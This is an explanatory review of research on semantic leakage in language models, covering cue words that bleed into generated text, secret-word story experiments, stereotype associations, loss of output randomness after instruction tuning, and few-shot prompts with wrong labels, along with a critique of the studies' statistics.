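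Human judges also saw the leakage, but BERTScore was a mediocre guide to which outputs they saw it in. Two native English speakers who didn't know the purpose of the study saw the cue and both outputs and chose the one more related to the cue, or neither. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, their Leak-Rate was 66.7, compared with 71.2 to 77.3 for the automatic measures. This means they chose the test output 33 percentage points more often than the control output. Agreement on Kendall's tau, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect, was 0.68 between the two judges but only 0.39 between the judges and BERTScore.

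The control prompts also have a weakness. They leave out the whole sentence containing the cue, whereas Misra and colleagues, in their priming tests on BERT, replaced the related word with an unrelated one. Any extra sentence gives a model something to continue, so the output may move closer to that sentence whatever it contains. Comparing "He likes yellow" with "He likes blue" would have controlled for this.

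In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) added everyday sentences such as "I lost my keys on the way here", chosen for their mood and not for any strong association. They still measured Leak-Rates between 69% and 91% on their hand-written prompts. Ordinary sentences may leak that much, or part of the score may come from adding any sentence at all. They also object to the measure itself, arguing that the similarity between a single word and a whole sentence is poorly defined.

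Gonen and colleagues tested only 109 prompts and chose cues with clear associations, so the rates don't show how often models leak in ordinary use. The paper's early version reports p-values below $10^{-100}$, which are too small to come from 109 observations. The calculation must have treated repeated runs of the same prompt as separate evidence. If each prompt counts once, GPT-4o's rate of 76.9 has a margin of error of up to 8 points either way. The rate is still far above 50, but the margin is wide enough to make small differences between models doubtful.

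### Small models and moods

In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) asked whether small models leak less because they have learned fewer associations. She tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the original prompts and on 720 new ones about colours. On the colour prompts, their Leak-Rates by BERTScore were 60.7, 71.8, 77.4 and 73.4, from the smallest model to the largest.

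The smallest model leaked least because it often wrote the same thing whatever the cue was. Whether the house in the prompt was charcoal black, emerald green or chestnut brown, the woman in the next sentence saw a "tree in the yard". In the 7-billion-parameter model's text, she saw a "ghostly figure" after charcoal black and a "squirrel on the roof" after chestnut brown. A model that responds to context will sometimes respond to the wrong parts of it, and Smilga points out that this also makes the text richer.

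The 3-billion-parameter model scored high mostly because of repetition. After a cake with "tangerine orange" icing, it described the candles as "tangerine orange" too. The Leak-Rate also penalises sensible repetition, such as when a woman sees a "green house" after the prompt describes a house as green.

The ghostly figure changes the mood as well as the subject. Köprü and colleagues tested mood by putting a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant sentence before unfinished sentences such as "The painting reveals". After "She checked the time on her watch", a small Llama model wrote that the painting revealed a faint message reading "I was here". After "She received an angry phone call", it wrote that the painting revealed "a dark secret about her husband's past".

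A program trained to recognise sentiment in tweets compared the outputs with and without the added sentence. On the hand-written prompts, the output moved towards the mood of the added sentence in 65% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Unpleasant sentences had more effect than pleasant ones, particularly in base models.

These results only partly agree with the earlier ones. Among the instruction-tuned Llama models, the rate fell from 73% at 1 billion parameters to 65% at 8 billion, the opposite of Smilga's trend. Among the base models, it hardly changed. Instruction tuning raised the rate in only two of six models on the hand-written prompts, but in five of six on a second set that a program assembled from web text. The finding that instruction-tuned models leak more may therefore apply only to the models and prompts that Gonen and colleagues used.

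Köprü and colleagues also tried telling the six instruction-tuned models to ignore irrelevant information. Across the two sets of prompts, the rate fell in four cases, rose in six and stayed the same in two. (*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) goes further and studies leakage of a word that the model has instructions to hide.)

### Is the influence undue?

Gonen and colleagues define semantic leakage as an "undue influence" of prompt words, meaning that the output is more closely related to the prompt than one would expect in natural text. Their experiment measures influence but doesn't test whether it is undue, because it compares a model's output with the same model's output without the cue. To show that the influence is undue, they would need to know what people write after the same prompts, and they didn't ask anyone to complete them. The human judges only rated the models' answers, and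 the researchers left the comparison with priming in people to future work. In *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, an interview with Blevins, Beeker asserts that people generally know not to make such assumptions, but gives no data.

One objection is that readers normally assume a writer mentions a detail because it matters. Someone who has to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a" has only one fact to use, and might well write "taxi driver" or "lemon farmer". As with Mr Frost, the prompt may also come from a children's book, and Gonen and colleagues compare the leaks to children's stories. On this view, "school bus driver" is a reasonable guess at how the text continues, even if it is a poor guess about the man's job.

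This reading fits some of their examples well. A children's author who names a heroine Coral probably does intend to send her to the beach. A man who has just watched a flamenco concert may be in Spain, so paella is a plausible dinner. The blue pan is harder to explain this way, although a defender could ask why the user mentioned its colour at all.

The objection is hardest to defend when the irrelevant word is part of an idiom. In one prompt, a woman gets cold feet when her turn to speak comes, and the next day an injury keeps her at home. Asked to name the body part she hurt, GPT-4o wrote "ankle". In another, a woman gives a man "the green light" for a project and he sends out invitations. GPT-3.5 made the envelope "bright green to match the theme of the project". Even a reader who assumes that every detail matters will conclude only that the woman was nervous and that the project had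 permission to go ahead, which has nothing to do with feet or colours. The objection would apply here only if the text were building up to a pun, which is possible but much rarer than the ordinary use of these phrases. However, the ankle example is weak evidence without many samples of the control, because ankle injuries are common.

Smilga's colour prompts allow a rough comparison on a larger scale. In 330 of them, the prompt mentions a literal colour and the model has to supply another ("White clouds floated in the summer sky. The fence was painted"). In another 60, the task is the same, but the colour in the prompt appears only in a name or a set phrase, such as "rose-colored glasses". If leakage depended on relevance, the second group should leak much less. Averaged over the four models, the leakage rates were 67.4 for the first group and 64.0 for the second by BERTScore, and 66.9 and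 67.3 by SentenceBERT. Without the 3-billion-parameter model, which kept repeating the cue, the second group leaked more. The two groups used different sentences and the individual models varied a lot, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it counts against the objection.

In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested whether a model leaks because it goes too far in building a coherent picture of one person. They attached the cue to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They ran 246 cues in this form and in two forms where both sentences concern the same person, using nine models, the newest of which was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. Every model's Leak-Rate stayed above 50% when the people differed, and four of the nine models leaked more than when both sentences concerned the same person.

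Chen and colleagues conclude that the presence of a concept is enough to cause leakage, and that leakage doesn't depend on building a profile of one person. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is slightly overstated. A reader who expects details to matter will also wonder why the text mentions Henry, since two people in consecutive sentences usually belong to the same story. The control was again the second sentence alone, so the experiment has the same weakness as the original.

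### Stereotypes

Gonen and colleagues suspected that much of the gender bias in language models is the same kind of leakage. A model learns that certain jobs and certain pronouns appear together in text, just as it learns that koalas and eucalyptus do, and the association affects its output even where it is irrelevant. Blevins told Beeker that such biases are "specific cases of semantic leakage" with more harmful consequences. This was a conjecture in 2024, and Chen and colleagues have since tested it.

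One experiment uses 124 concepts with a gender stereotype, such as a cosmetics store, a hardware store, ballet and wrestling. In the direct condition, a person engages with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect condition, the concept is only part of the scene ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). The model then has to give the person's likely gender.

The two conditions separate reasonable inference from association better than the yellow prompt does. Chen and colleagues treat both sentences as uninformative about gender. That is debatable for the first, since most customers of a cosmetics store are probably women, but walking past one is hardly evidence of gender. A model that reasoned about the person should therefore shift its answer much less in the indirect condition.

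Over all the concepts, walking past one shifted the answers 73% as much as engaging with it. For concepts stereotyped as female, walking past raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. The researchers also measured the next-token probabilities of four base models right after the first sentence, where the next word might be "She" or "He". Engaging with the concept multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2 on average, and walking past it multiplied them by about 1.9 (assuming the paper's logarithms are natural). For concepts stereotyped as male, two of the four models shifted more from walking past than from engaging. Part of the shift towards "She" may come from imperfect controls, because walking past gender-neutral places such as a coffee shop also raised its probability slightly.

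Inference could still explain the effect. Stories that mention a nail salon may have more women in them, including women who only walk past it, which would make "She" a good prediction of the next word. This explanation works less well when the prompt asks outright, "What is the likely gender of the person?", because that question is about the person, not about how a story continues. Chen and colleagues used both the question and an unfinished sentence but pooled the answers, so their figures don't show whether the effect is equally strong in each.

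## A secret word that shows up in a story

Most leakage tests don't tell the model that the cue is irrelevant, so a defender of the inference account can argue that the model was given no reason to ignore it. GPT-4o, for example, wasn't told that a taste for yellow has nothing to do with a man's job. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ari Holtzman and Peter West made that argument much harder to defend. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word, refer to it or hint at it in any way, and asked for a short story of five to eight paragraphs.

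The secret word never appeared in any of the stories. But when it was "violin", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a woman who finds "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant" on a shelf and draws a bow across it. When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish "the great lens".

Holtzman and West used fifteen words, some concrete (umbrella, cactus, telescope), some abstract (justice, entropy, nostalgia) and some chosen as neutral (bracket, Tuesday, invoice). They measured the leakage with a second model, the guesser, normally another copy of the writer. In the main test, the guesser was given two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a particular word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a harder test, it was given one story and had up to 20 guesses at the exact word.

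| Model | Right story, writer told not to reveal the word (%) | Right story, writer told to avoid everything associated with it (%) | Exact word named, out of 30 (not to reveal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0 |
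| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 1 |

The clues are in the text itself, so a model can find them without recognising its own habits. Opus picked the right DeepSeek story 86.7% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did.

### Fifteen stories and 420 trials

The paper reports that most of these percentages differ significantly from chance, with p-values below 0.001 based on 420 trials per model, but those p-values are too small.

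Fifteen words make 105 pairs, and each pair was shown in both orders with a question about each of its two words, for a total of 105 × 2 × 2 = 420 trials. The paper's comments on individual outputs also imply one story per word, so each model wrote only fifteen stories in each condition, and each story took part in 56 trials. The binomial test that Holtzman and West used treats the 420 answers as independent, but they aren't, because a "copper" story set in a mine will win nearly every comparison about copper. GPT-5.4's results show how strongly answers about the same word are correlated: 100% for "entropy", 86% for "justice", 4% for "copper" and 0% for "bracket".

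A rough correction is possible. Suppose that the guesser, when asked about copper, ranks all fifteen stories by how well they fit the word and always picks the higher-ranked one. The score for "copper" is then the share of the other fourteen stories that rank below the copper story. If the secrets had no influence on the stories, the copper story would be equally likely to hold any of the fifteen ranks, and the standard deviation of its score would be

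$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2-1}{12\times 14^2}}\approx 0.31$$

The average over fifteen words then has a standard error of about $0.31/\sqrt{15}\approx 0.08$, or 8 percentage points. The binomial test assumes 2.4 points. (Eight is a cautious figure. A guesser that chooses inconsistently, or by position, gives single-word scores closer to 50% and a smaller error.)

With this wider error, Llama 4, Opus and DeepSeek are still about 3.5 standard errors above 50%, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Sonnet is 2.6 above, which is fairly convincing, and Grok is 1.7 above, which isn't. GPT-5.4 and Gemini are within about one standard error of 50%, so this test doesn't support the paper's claim that all seven models leak. Holtzman and West call GPT-5.4's low score systematic because it did very well on some words and very badly on others. But stories unrelated to the words would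 produce the same spread, with about one word in fifteen scoring 0% and about one in fifteen scoring 100%.

GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% on two more lists of words, with new stories each time (41.0% and 32.6%). The three results together are about 2.5 standard errors below chance, so the effect may be real. Writing several stories for each word would show whether it is. The paper's corrections can't show this because they account for the number of tests but not for the dependence between trials.

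The exact guesses are convincing for a different reason. Guessing "violin" by luck is very unlikely, even in 20 attempts. With thirty trials and fifteen words, some words must have been reused, perhaps because the researchers had two versions of the guessing prompt. Even so, Opus got 14 out of 30, far more than luck would explain, given that the whole control condition produced only one false hit, from Llama 4.

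### Writing away from the word

Holtzman and West also tried a much stronger instruction, which told the model to write about something completely unrelated to the secret and to avoid any themes, imagery or word choices that a reader could associate with it. Six of the seven models scored well below 50%, and GPT-5.4 fell to 8.8%, about five standard errors below chance even by the cautious estimate. When the secret word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate at the kitchen wall and drives off at over ninety.

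A model that hides its secret word well scores below 50%, not exactly 50%, because the guesser has to pick whichever of two stories fits the word better. If each story avoids only its own secret word, the violin story is sure to have no violins in it, while the other story might, so the guesser tends to pick the other one. To score 50%, the model would have to write about violins as often as it would if it had never seen the word.

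Ten or eleven of Sonnet's fifteen hiding stories were set in a lighthouse, including the ones for "violin", "bracket" and "copper". The story for "lighthouse" was set in a hospital waiting room. Anyone who had read the whole set could have worked out that secret word because the usual setting was missing.

Holtzman and West conclude that models can't be neutral about a secret and write either towards it or away from it. That fits the data, but the models were told to avoid the secret, not to be neutral about it, so a low score partly reflects how well they followed instructions. Avoidance also made the word harder to guess directly, and exact guesses across all seven models fell from 45 out of 210 to 2. To use the clues that remain, a reader needs a short list of candidate words and has to know that the writer was avoiding one of them. When the researchers told the guesser to look for conspicuous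 absences, it scored 69.8% on Grok's stories and 59.5% on Opus's, but below 50% on those of the other four models they tried.

Another prompt kept the secret word but told the model to focus on a decoy word and to mention neither. For Llama 4, the influence shifted almost completely from the secret to the decoy. The guesser's score for the secret fell to 51%, while its score for the decoy was 71%. The influence shifted partly for DeepSeek and Opus, and hardly at all for Sonnet.

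In the 75 decoy trials with free guessing, the guesser named the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both for the same story. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes towards one concept at a time. The evidence is weak because, if the two kinds of hit were independent, they would coincide in only 1.4 trials on average, and in about one experiment out of five they wouldn't coincide at all.

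### Where the word stands, which word it is and how big the model is

In all the results so far, the secret was in the system prompt. Moving it into the user's message raised DeepSeek's score from 77.6% to 93.6%, Sonnet's from 70.5% to 86.9%, Llama 4's from 79.3% to 88.6% and GPT-5.4's from 41.9% to 55.5%. Opus's score barely changed. A likely reason for the increases is that the word is next to the request for a story, where it looks more like material for one.

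The fifteen words also suited stories rather well, since a story about a violin or a lighthouse is easy to imagine and recognise. With fifteen nouns drawn at random from a list of fairly common English words, such as "consumer", "pair" and "banker", the scores dropped to between 60.0% and 69.5% for the four models that had leaked most, and GPT-5.4 scored 41.0%. With a standard error of 8 points, hardly any of these results is convincing by itself. The average over all five models is 59.9%, about 2.7 standard errors above chance, so ordinary nouns probably leak too, but less.

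Leakage seemed to depend heavily on model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. Google's Gemma 3 scored 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep track of the system prompt better over a long text and write more varied stories. If each small model also judged its own stories, as was the default, a simpler possibility is that it failed to detect leaks that were there. Having Opus judge the small models' stories would distinguish between the two explanations.

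### Why a story and not a joke

The researchers gave five of the models other writing tasks, with the same secrets and the instruction not to reveal them.

| Task | Typical length in words | Llama 4 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short story | 450 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 70.5 | 41.9 |
| Joke with a long set-up | 450 | 56.7 | 59.8 | 70.0 | 71.9 | 43.3 |
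| Five-paragraph essay | 380 | 71.4 | 53.3 | 51.2 | 45.2 | 49.5 |
| Short joke | 12 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 54.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Short jokes show no leakage. For eleven of the fifteen secrets, Opus told the same joke, about scientists who don't trust atoms because they make up everything. For the other four, it told one about a librarian and a book on paranoia. Length alone can't explain which formats leak, because essays are nearly as long as stories and only Llama 4's essays leaked. A five-paragraph essay has a fixed plan of introduction, three arguments and conclusion, while a story leaves open the setting, the hero's name, the trouble and the objects in the room.

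Small effects on many choices can add up. As a hypothetical example, suppose a story contains 20 free choices, and the secret word "violin" raises the chance of a musical option from 5% to 10% in each. Someone trying to tell a violin story from another story would be right 52.5% of the time if they saw only one choice from each, barely better than chance. Counting the musical details across all 20 choices would raise their accuracy to 72%, even though the word's effect on each choice is the same.

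In a real story, each choice becomes part of the context for the next, so the choices aren't independent like this. The secret word may have influenced only the first choice, such as setting the story in a concert hall, and the strings and bows then follow from that. A longer story can therefore make the word easier to guess, both because the word has more chances to influence the text and because a single early effect becomes easier to notice.

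In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested how much one early token can affect the text that follows. They illustrate the idea with a story that starts "Billy woke up in a", where "hotel" and "spaceship" lead to very different plots. They went through an answer from GPT-3.5 token by token. At each position, they substituted every alternative to which the model gave at least a 5% probability, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded how each one ended. A forking token is one whose replacement markedly changes the set of outcomes.

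They found many forking tokens in reasoning tasks, some as trivial as an opening bracket. The evidence from stories is thinner. The model had to finish each story with one of two given endings, and the odds of the endings changed abruptly in only 7% of the stories, about two out of thirty. Stories looked much less stable by another measure. On average, the model had only a 27% chance of finishing a story without sampling a token that would strongly shift the ending. Both figures come from an old model and concern endings, not the settings and objects that give a secret away. They show that a single token can redirect a text, but they don't measure how often that happens in free storytelling.

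### Too little noise to hide in

A secret would be hard to spot if stories varied wildly for no reason at all. Holtzman and West suggest that instruction-tuned models add too little randomness of their own to cover the traces. Information theory makes the idea precise. Let $S$ be the secret and $Y$ the text. Entropy, written $H$, measures how unpredictable something is, in bits. The information that a text carries about the secret is

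$$I(S;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid S)$$

where $H(Y)$ is how much the texts vary overall, and $H(Y\mid S)$ is how much they still vary when the secret stays the same. The second term is the noise. If a model has little of it, most of the variation between its stories must come from the secret.

The formula also explains why the jokes didn't reveal the secret word. Opus told one joke eleven times and another four times, which is at most 0.84 bits of variation. Identifying one of fifteen words takes 3.9 bits, so the jokes couldn't have identified the word even if Opus had used it to choose them. A lack of randomness can therefore prevent leakage or cause it, depending on whether the model writes the same text for every secret or a different text for each.

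Holtzman and West describe a "finite entropy budget" that the prompt limits. This can't be literally true, because the writers ran at temperature 1 and sampling adds a random draw at every token. But the draws make little difference if one token has nearly all the probability, and there is good evidence that instruction tuning pushes models in that direction.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with a quantity they call the branching factor,

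$$B=\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{N}H(Y)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $H$ is in natural units instead of bits. It's roughly the number of tokens that are real options at each step. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, instruction tuning cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. In one training pipeline for which every stage is public, the figure for story writing fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.35 after the first stage of tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, and to 2.17 after training on people's preferences.

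The branching factor also tends to fall as a text grows, including in base models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first part of a text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again, so the narrowing seems to come from the model conditioning on its own earlier output. In a story, the model therefore has most of its freedom near the beginning, where the secret word is close by and little other text influences the output.

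The loss of randomness appears even when a prompt asks for a random choice. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7, while Meta's instruction-tuned version answered 7 most of the time. They also had models play hide-and-seek against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always searched the likeliest spot. A player choosing at random would escape about 86% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped in 75.5% of rounds and its instruction-tuned version in 31.0%.

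Models also give similar answers to the same everyday request, though researchers disagree about how similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from 25 models and compared them by embedding similarity. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

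Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is too easy. Two answers to the same request share a topic and format even if their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Neither paper has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that answers can be very concentrated. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 604 of the 750 answers compared time to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

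All this supports the premise that instruction-tuned models are unusually predictable, though the support isn't fully independent, since Holtzman or West co-wrote three of the papers on it, including the one on forking tokens. It doesn't show that predictability causes the leakage, and Holtzman and West didn't compare base models with tuned ones or vary the writer's temperature. Earlier leakage tests don't help much because their results are mixed. Gonen and colleagues found more leakage after instruction tuning, but Köprü and colleagues mostly didn't on their hand-written prompts. If predictability does cause the leakage, raising the temperature should bring the guesser's score closer to 50% while the stories still make sense.

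### Being told not to mention something

When people try not to think of something, it often comes to mind more easily, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. The same might happen in a language model, because a prompt that forbids a word has to contain it.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested "do not mention X" instructions followed by various kinds of distracting text. They report that rebound appeared immediately after the instruction and grew stronger when the distracting text was longer or meaningful. Repetition helped the model suppress the word.

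Rebound in the full psychological sense is the stronger claim that forbidding a concept makes it more accessible than simply mentioning it would. *Can You Keep a Secret?* tests this for stories with a prompt that gives the word without asking for secrecy. With that prompt, the guesser picked the right story 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models in that test. Telling the models not to reveal the word lowered the score by 20 to 27 points for Llama 4, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4. Opus stayed at 78% either way. The prohibition reduced the word's influence in four models and didn't increase it in any.

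*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found the same order inside the network. Researchers could recover a concept from a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, most accurately after a plain mention, less accurately after an instruction to suppress it, and far less accurately when it was absent. A few parts of the networks responded more strongly to suppression than to mention, but there was no consistent rebound overall. On this evidence, "do not mention violins" is only partly effective, but it is better than mentioning violins without that instruction, and leaving the word out of the prompt would be better still.

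In experiments presented in 2025 as part of its research on introspection, Anthropic asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. In the comparison condition, the researchers told the model not to think about aquariums. They then measured how closely the activations for each token of the sentence matched the pattern they had previously found for that word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the details, and Axios covered the research in *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025).

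The match was stronger when the models were told to think about the word, but in most of them it was above the level for random words even when they were told not to. The wording had to be a real instruction or incentive to make much difference. Statements such as "I don't often think about aquariums" and "I often think about aquariums" had nearly the same effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

In older Claude models, the word's pattern was still detectable in the network's last layer, just before the model produces next-token probabilities. In Opus 4.1, it had faded to the background level by that point. A word can therefore be active inside a model and have almost no effect on what the model writes. Anthropic has since described a set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that can be active without the model writing that word. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder*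 (2026) reports one of Anthropic's examples, in which Claude was told to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying a sentence.

This contrasts with Opus 4.6 putting lighthouses into its stories. The models are different versions of Claude, but the tasks probably differ more. When a model copies a sentence, one token is right at each step and has nearly all the probability, so even a fairly strong push towards "aquarium" wouldn't change the output. At the start of a story, dozens of settings may be about equally likely, and a very weak push can be enough to determine which one the model picks.

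## Few-shot prompts with wrong labels

The cues so far changed what a model wrote about. A prompt can also determine which task the model performs, often by showing a few worked examples. Suppose a prompt contains three film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review with no word after it. A model that continues the pattern will classify the fourth review by writing one of those two words. This is a few-shot prompt, and the word after each review is its label. A prompt without examples is a zero-shot prompt.

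Few-shot prompts became popular with OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model every task purely as text and left its 175 billion parameters unchanged. On some tasks, GPT-3 still came close to the best systems trained specially for them. A change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

The word "learning" suggests that the model works out the task from the examples. On the inference account, the examples are evidence, like "hath", of a kind of text the model already knows how to continue. Wrong labels can help distinguish the two explanations. A glowing review labelled "negative" still indicates that the text is a list of reviews and verdicts, but a model that learned the task from it would learn to label positive reviews as negative.

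### Finding a task the model already knows

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that GPT-3 often uses examples to locate a task it learned in training, rather than to learn a new one. Their main case was translation. Ten French sentences with English versions aren't enough to learn French from, so a model that translates well after reading them must already have known the language.

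They tested this with two smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Prompt | Number of examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's original format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's original format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" before the two sentences | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
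| "French:" and "English:" before the two sentences | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" and "English:" before the two sentences | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A sentence introducing a "masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

When the prompt used the two language names and colons, ten examples raised Curie's score by 0.1 points, but a single example lowered it by almost six. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that the model had treated the example as an earlier part of the same story, and that the example's meaning had affected the translation. They called this semantic contamination, and it looks very much like the semantic leakage that Gonen and colleagues later measured.

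The paper also claims that zero-shot prompts can beat few-shot ones, but the evidence is weaker. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for its 13-billion-parameter model, which Reynolds and McDonell take to be Curie. None of the zero-shot prompts in the table comes near that. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run 64 examples. Their rerun of OpenAI's one-example prompt scored 24.1, while OpenAI had reported 31.4, so something else differed between the two sets of tests. They also tried only this one task in detail.

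Reynolds and McDonell use the term "signifier" for a pattern, such as "French:" and "English:", that calls up a behaviour the model has already learned. A signifier can be a single word such as "translate", a longer description of the task, or just a layout. It doesn't explain how to do the task or show anyone doing it.

A memetic proxy works in a similar way, but through a familiar character or situation that stands for a whole set of intentions. A user could put a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand to get a particular kind of answer, or set up a conversation between a teacher and a student to get thorough, simple explanations with corrections. Reynolds and McDonell warn that asking for such explanations directly may produce a comic dialogue in which the model objects to everything.

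Most of this advice comes from experience with GPT-3 rather than experiments. The "masterful French translator" is the only proxy in the table. It scored 3 points higher than the colon prompt with Babbage and 0.4 points lower with Curie.

They also recommend writing prompts that rule out unwanted continuations, instead of merely allowing the wanted one. This is another use of the likelihood ratio, since a good signifier is common in the wanted kind of text and rare in every other kind.

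### Replacing the labels at random

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels of the examples in few-shot prompts with random ones. They used six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, and 26 datasets in which the model chooses from a set of answers, such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples.

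They obtained answers in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the review. The channel method puts each label before the review and picks the one that makes the review most probable.

Random labels lowered the scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification tasks and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Models usually still did much better with randomly labeled examples than with none.

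Random labels are a fairly gentle test, because with two possible labels about half will be correct by chance. Min and colleagues therefore also tested examples with only wrong labels. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on few-shot prompts, kept 92% of the benefit of having examples on classification tasks and all of it on multiple-choice tasks. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit on multiple-choice tasks. On classification tasks it lost nearly 10 points, but still did better than with no examples.

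They then altered other parts of the examples, using MetaICL and GPT-J.

| Change to the examples | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences in place of the reviews or questions | 3 to 16 points lower, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
| Random English words in place of the labels | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Only the inputs or only the labels, with no pairs | Close to the score without examples, or worse |

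The pairs helped even when their content was nonsense. With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of the benefit in classification when the examples were random sentences with random labels from the right set. This result is a poor guide to other models, because MetaICL's extra training on few-shot prompts seems to have taught it to rely on the format and ignore nearly everything else.

Min and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned from ordinary text that praise goes with "positive", and that the examples mainly got them to use this knowledge. They point out that few-shot prompts may fail on tasks whose rule the model hasn't learned. They also cite a similar experiment by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, whose examples were worked solutions to problems such as maths questions. Wrong equations hurt performance less than expected, but a solution taken from a different problem hurt it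 a lot.

### When the labels matter

An average over many datasets can hide large differences between them. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-J's accuracy on one hate speech dataset was 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels, using 17 classification datasets. In their own setup the average slope was 0.309, so going from all correct to all wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 31 points. On that line, random labels in a two-way choice would lower it by about 15 points, far more than the 2.6 that Min and colleagues reported.

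Part of the gap arises because the 0.309 is for the direct method, while Min and colleagues also used the channel method, where labels mattered less. They scored classification differently too, with a measure that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.

Another part comes from tasks that the models couldn't do. Yoo and colleagues found that where labels made little difference, the model was usually struggling to beat random guessing. Min and colleagues say in a footnote that three of their models, with the direct method, did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. Wrong labels can't lower a model's accuracy much if it is already guessing, so including its results makes labels look less important than they are.

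Another limitation of random labels is that they contain no rule for a model to learn. Later experiments used labels that consistently follow a new rule. The table uses film reviews to show what each kind of label can reveal.

| Labels on the examples | Label of a glowing review | Score of a model that only recognises the task | Score of a model that follows the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | High | High |
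| Random | positive or negative | High | Near chance |
| Flipped | negative | High | Far below chance |
| Arbitrary | foo | Chance | High |

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, called the two abilities task recognition and task learning. Task recognition uses the inputs and labels but not how they are paired, while task learning picks up a new rule from the pairs. The researchers compared correct, random and arbitrary labels on 16 datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. For the arbitrary labels, they mostly used numbers. They reassigned these labels to the classes for each prompt and left out any wording that revealed the task.

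With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points when given eight examples. With arbitrary labels, small models did badly however many examples they had, but large models improved steadily as the number grew. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones.

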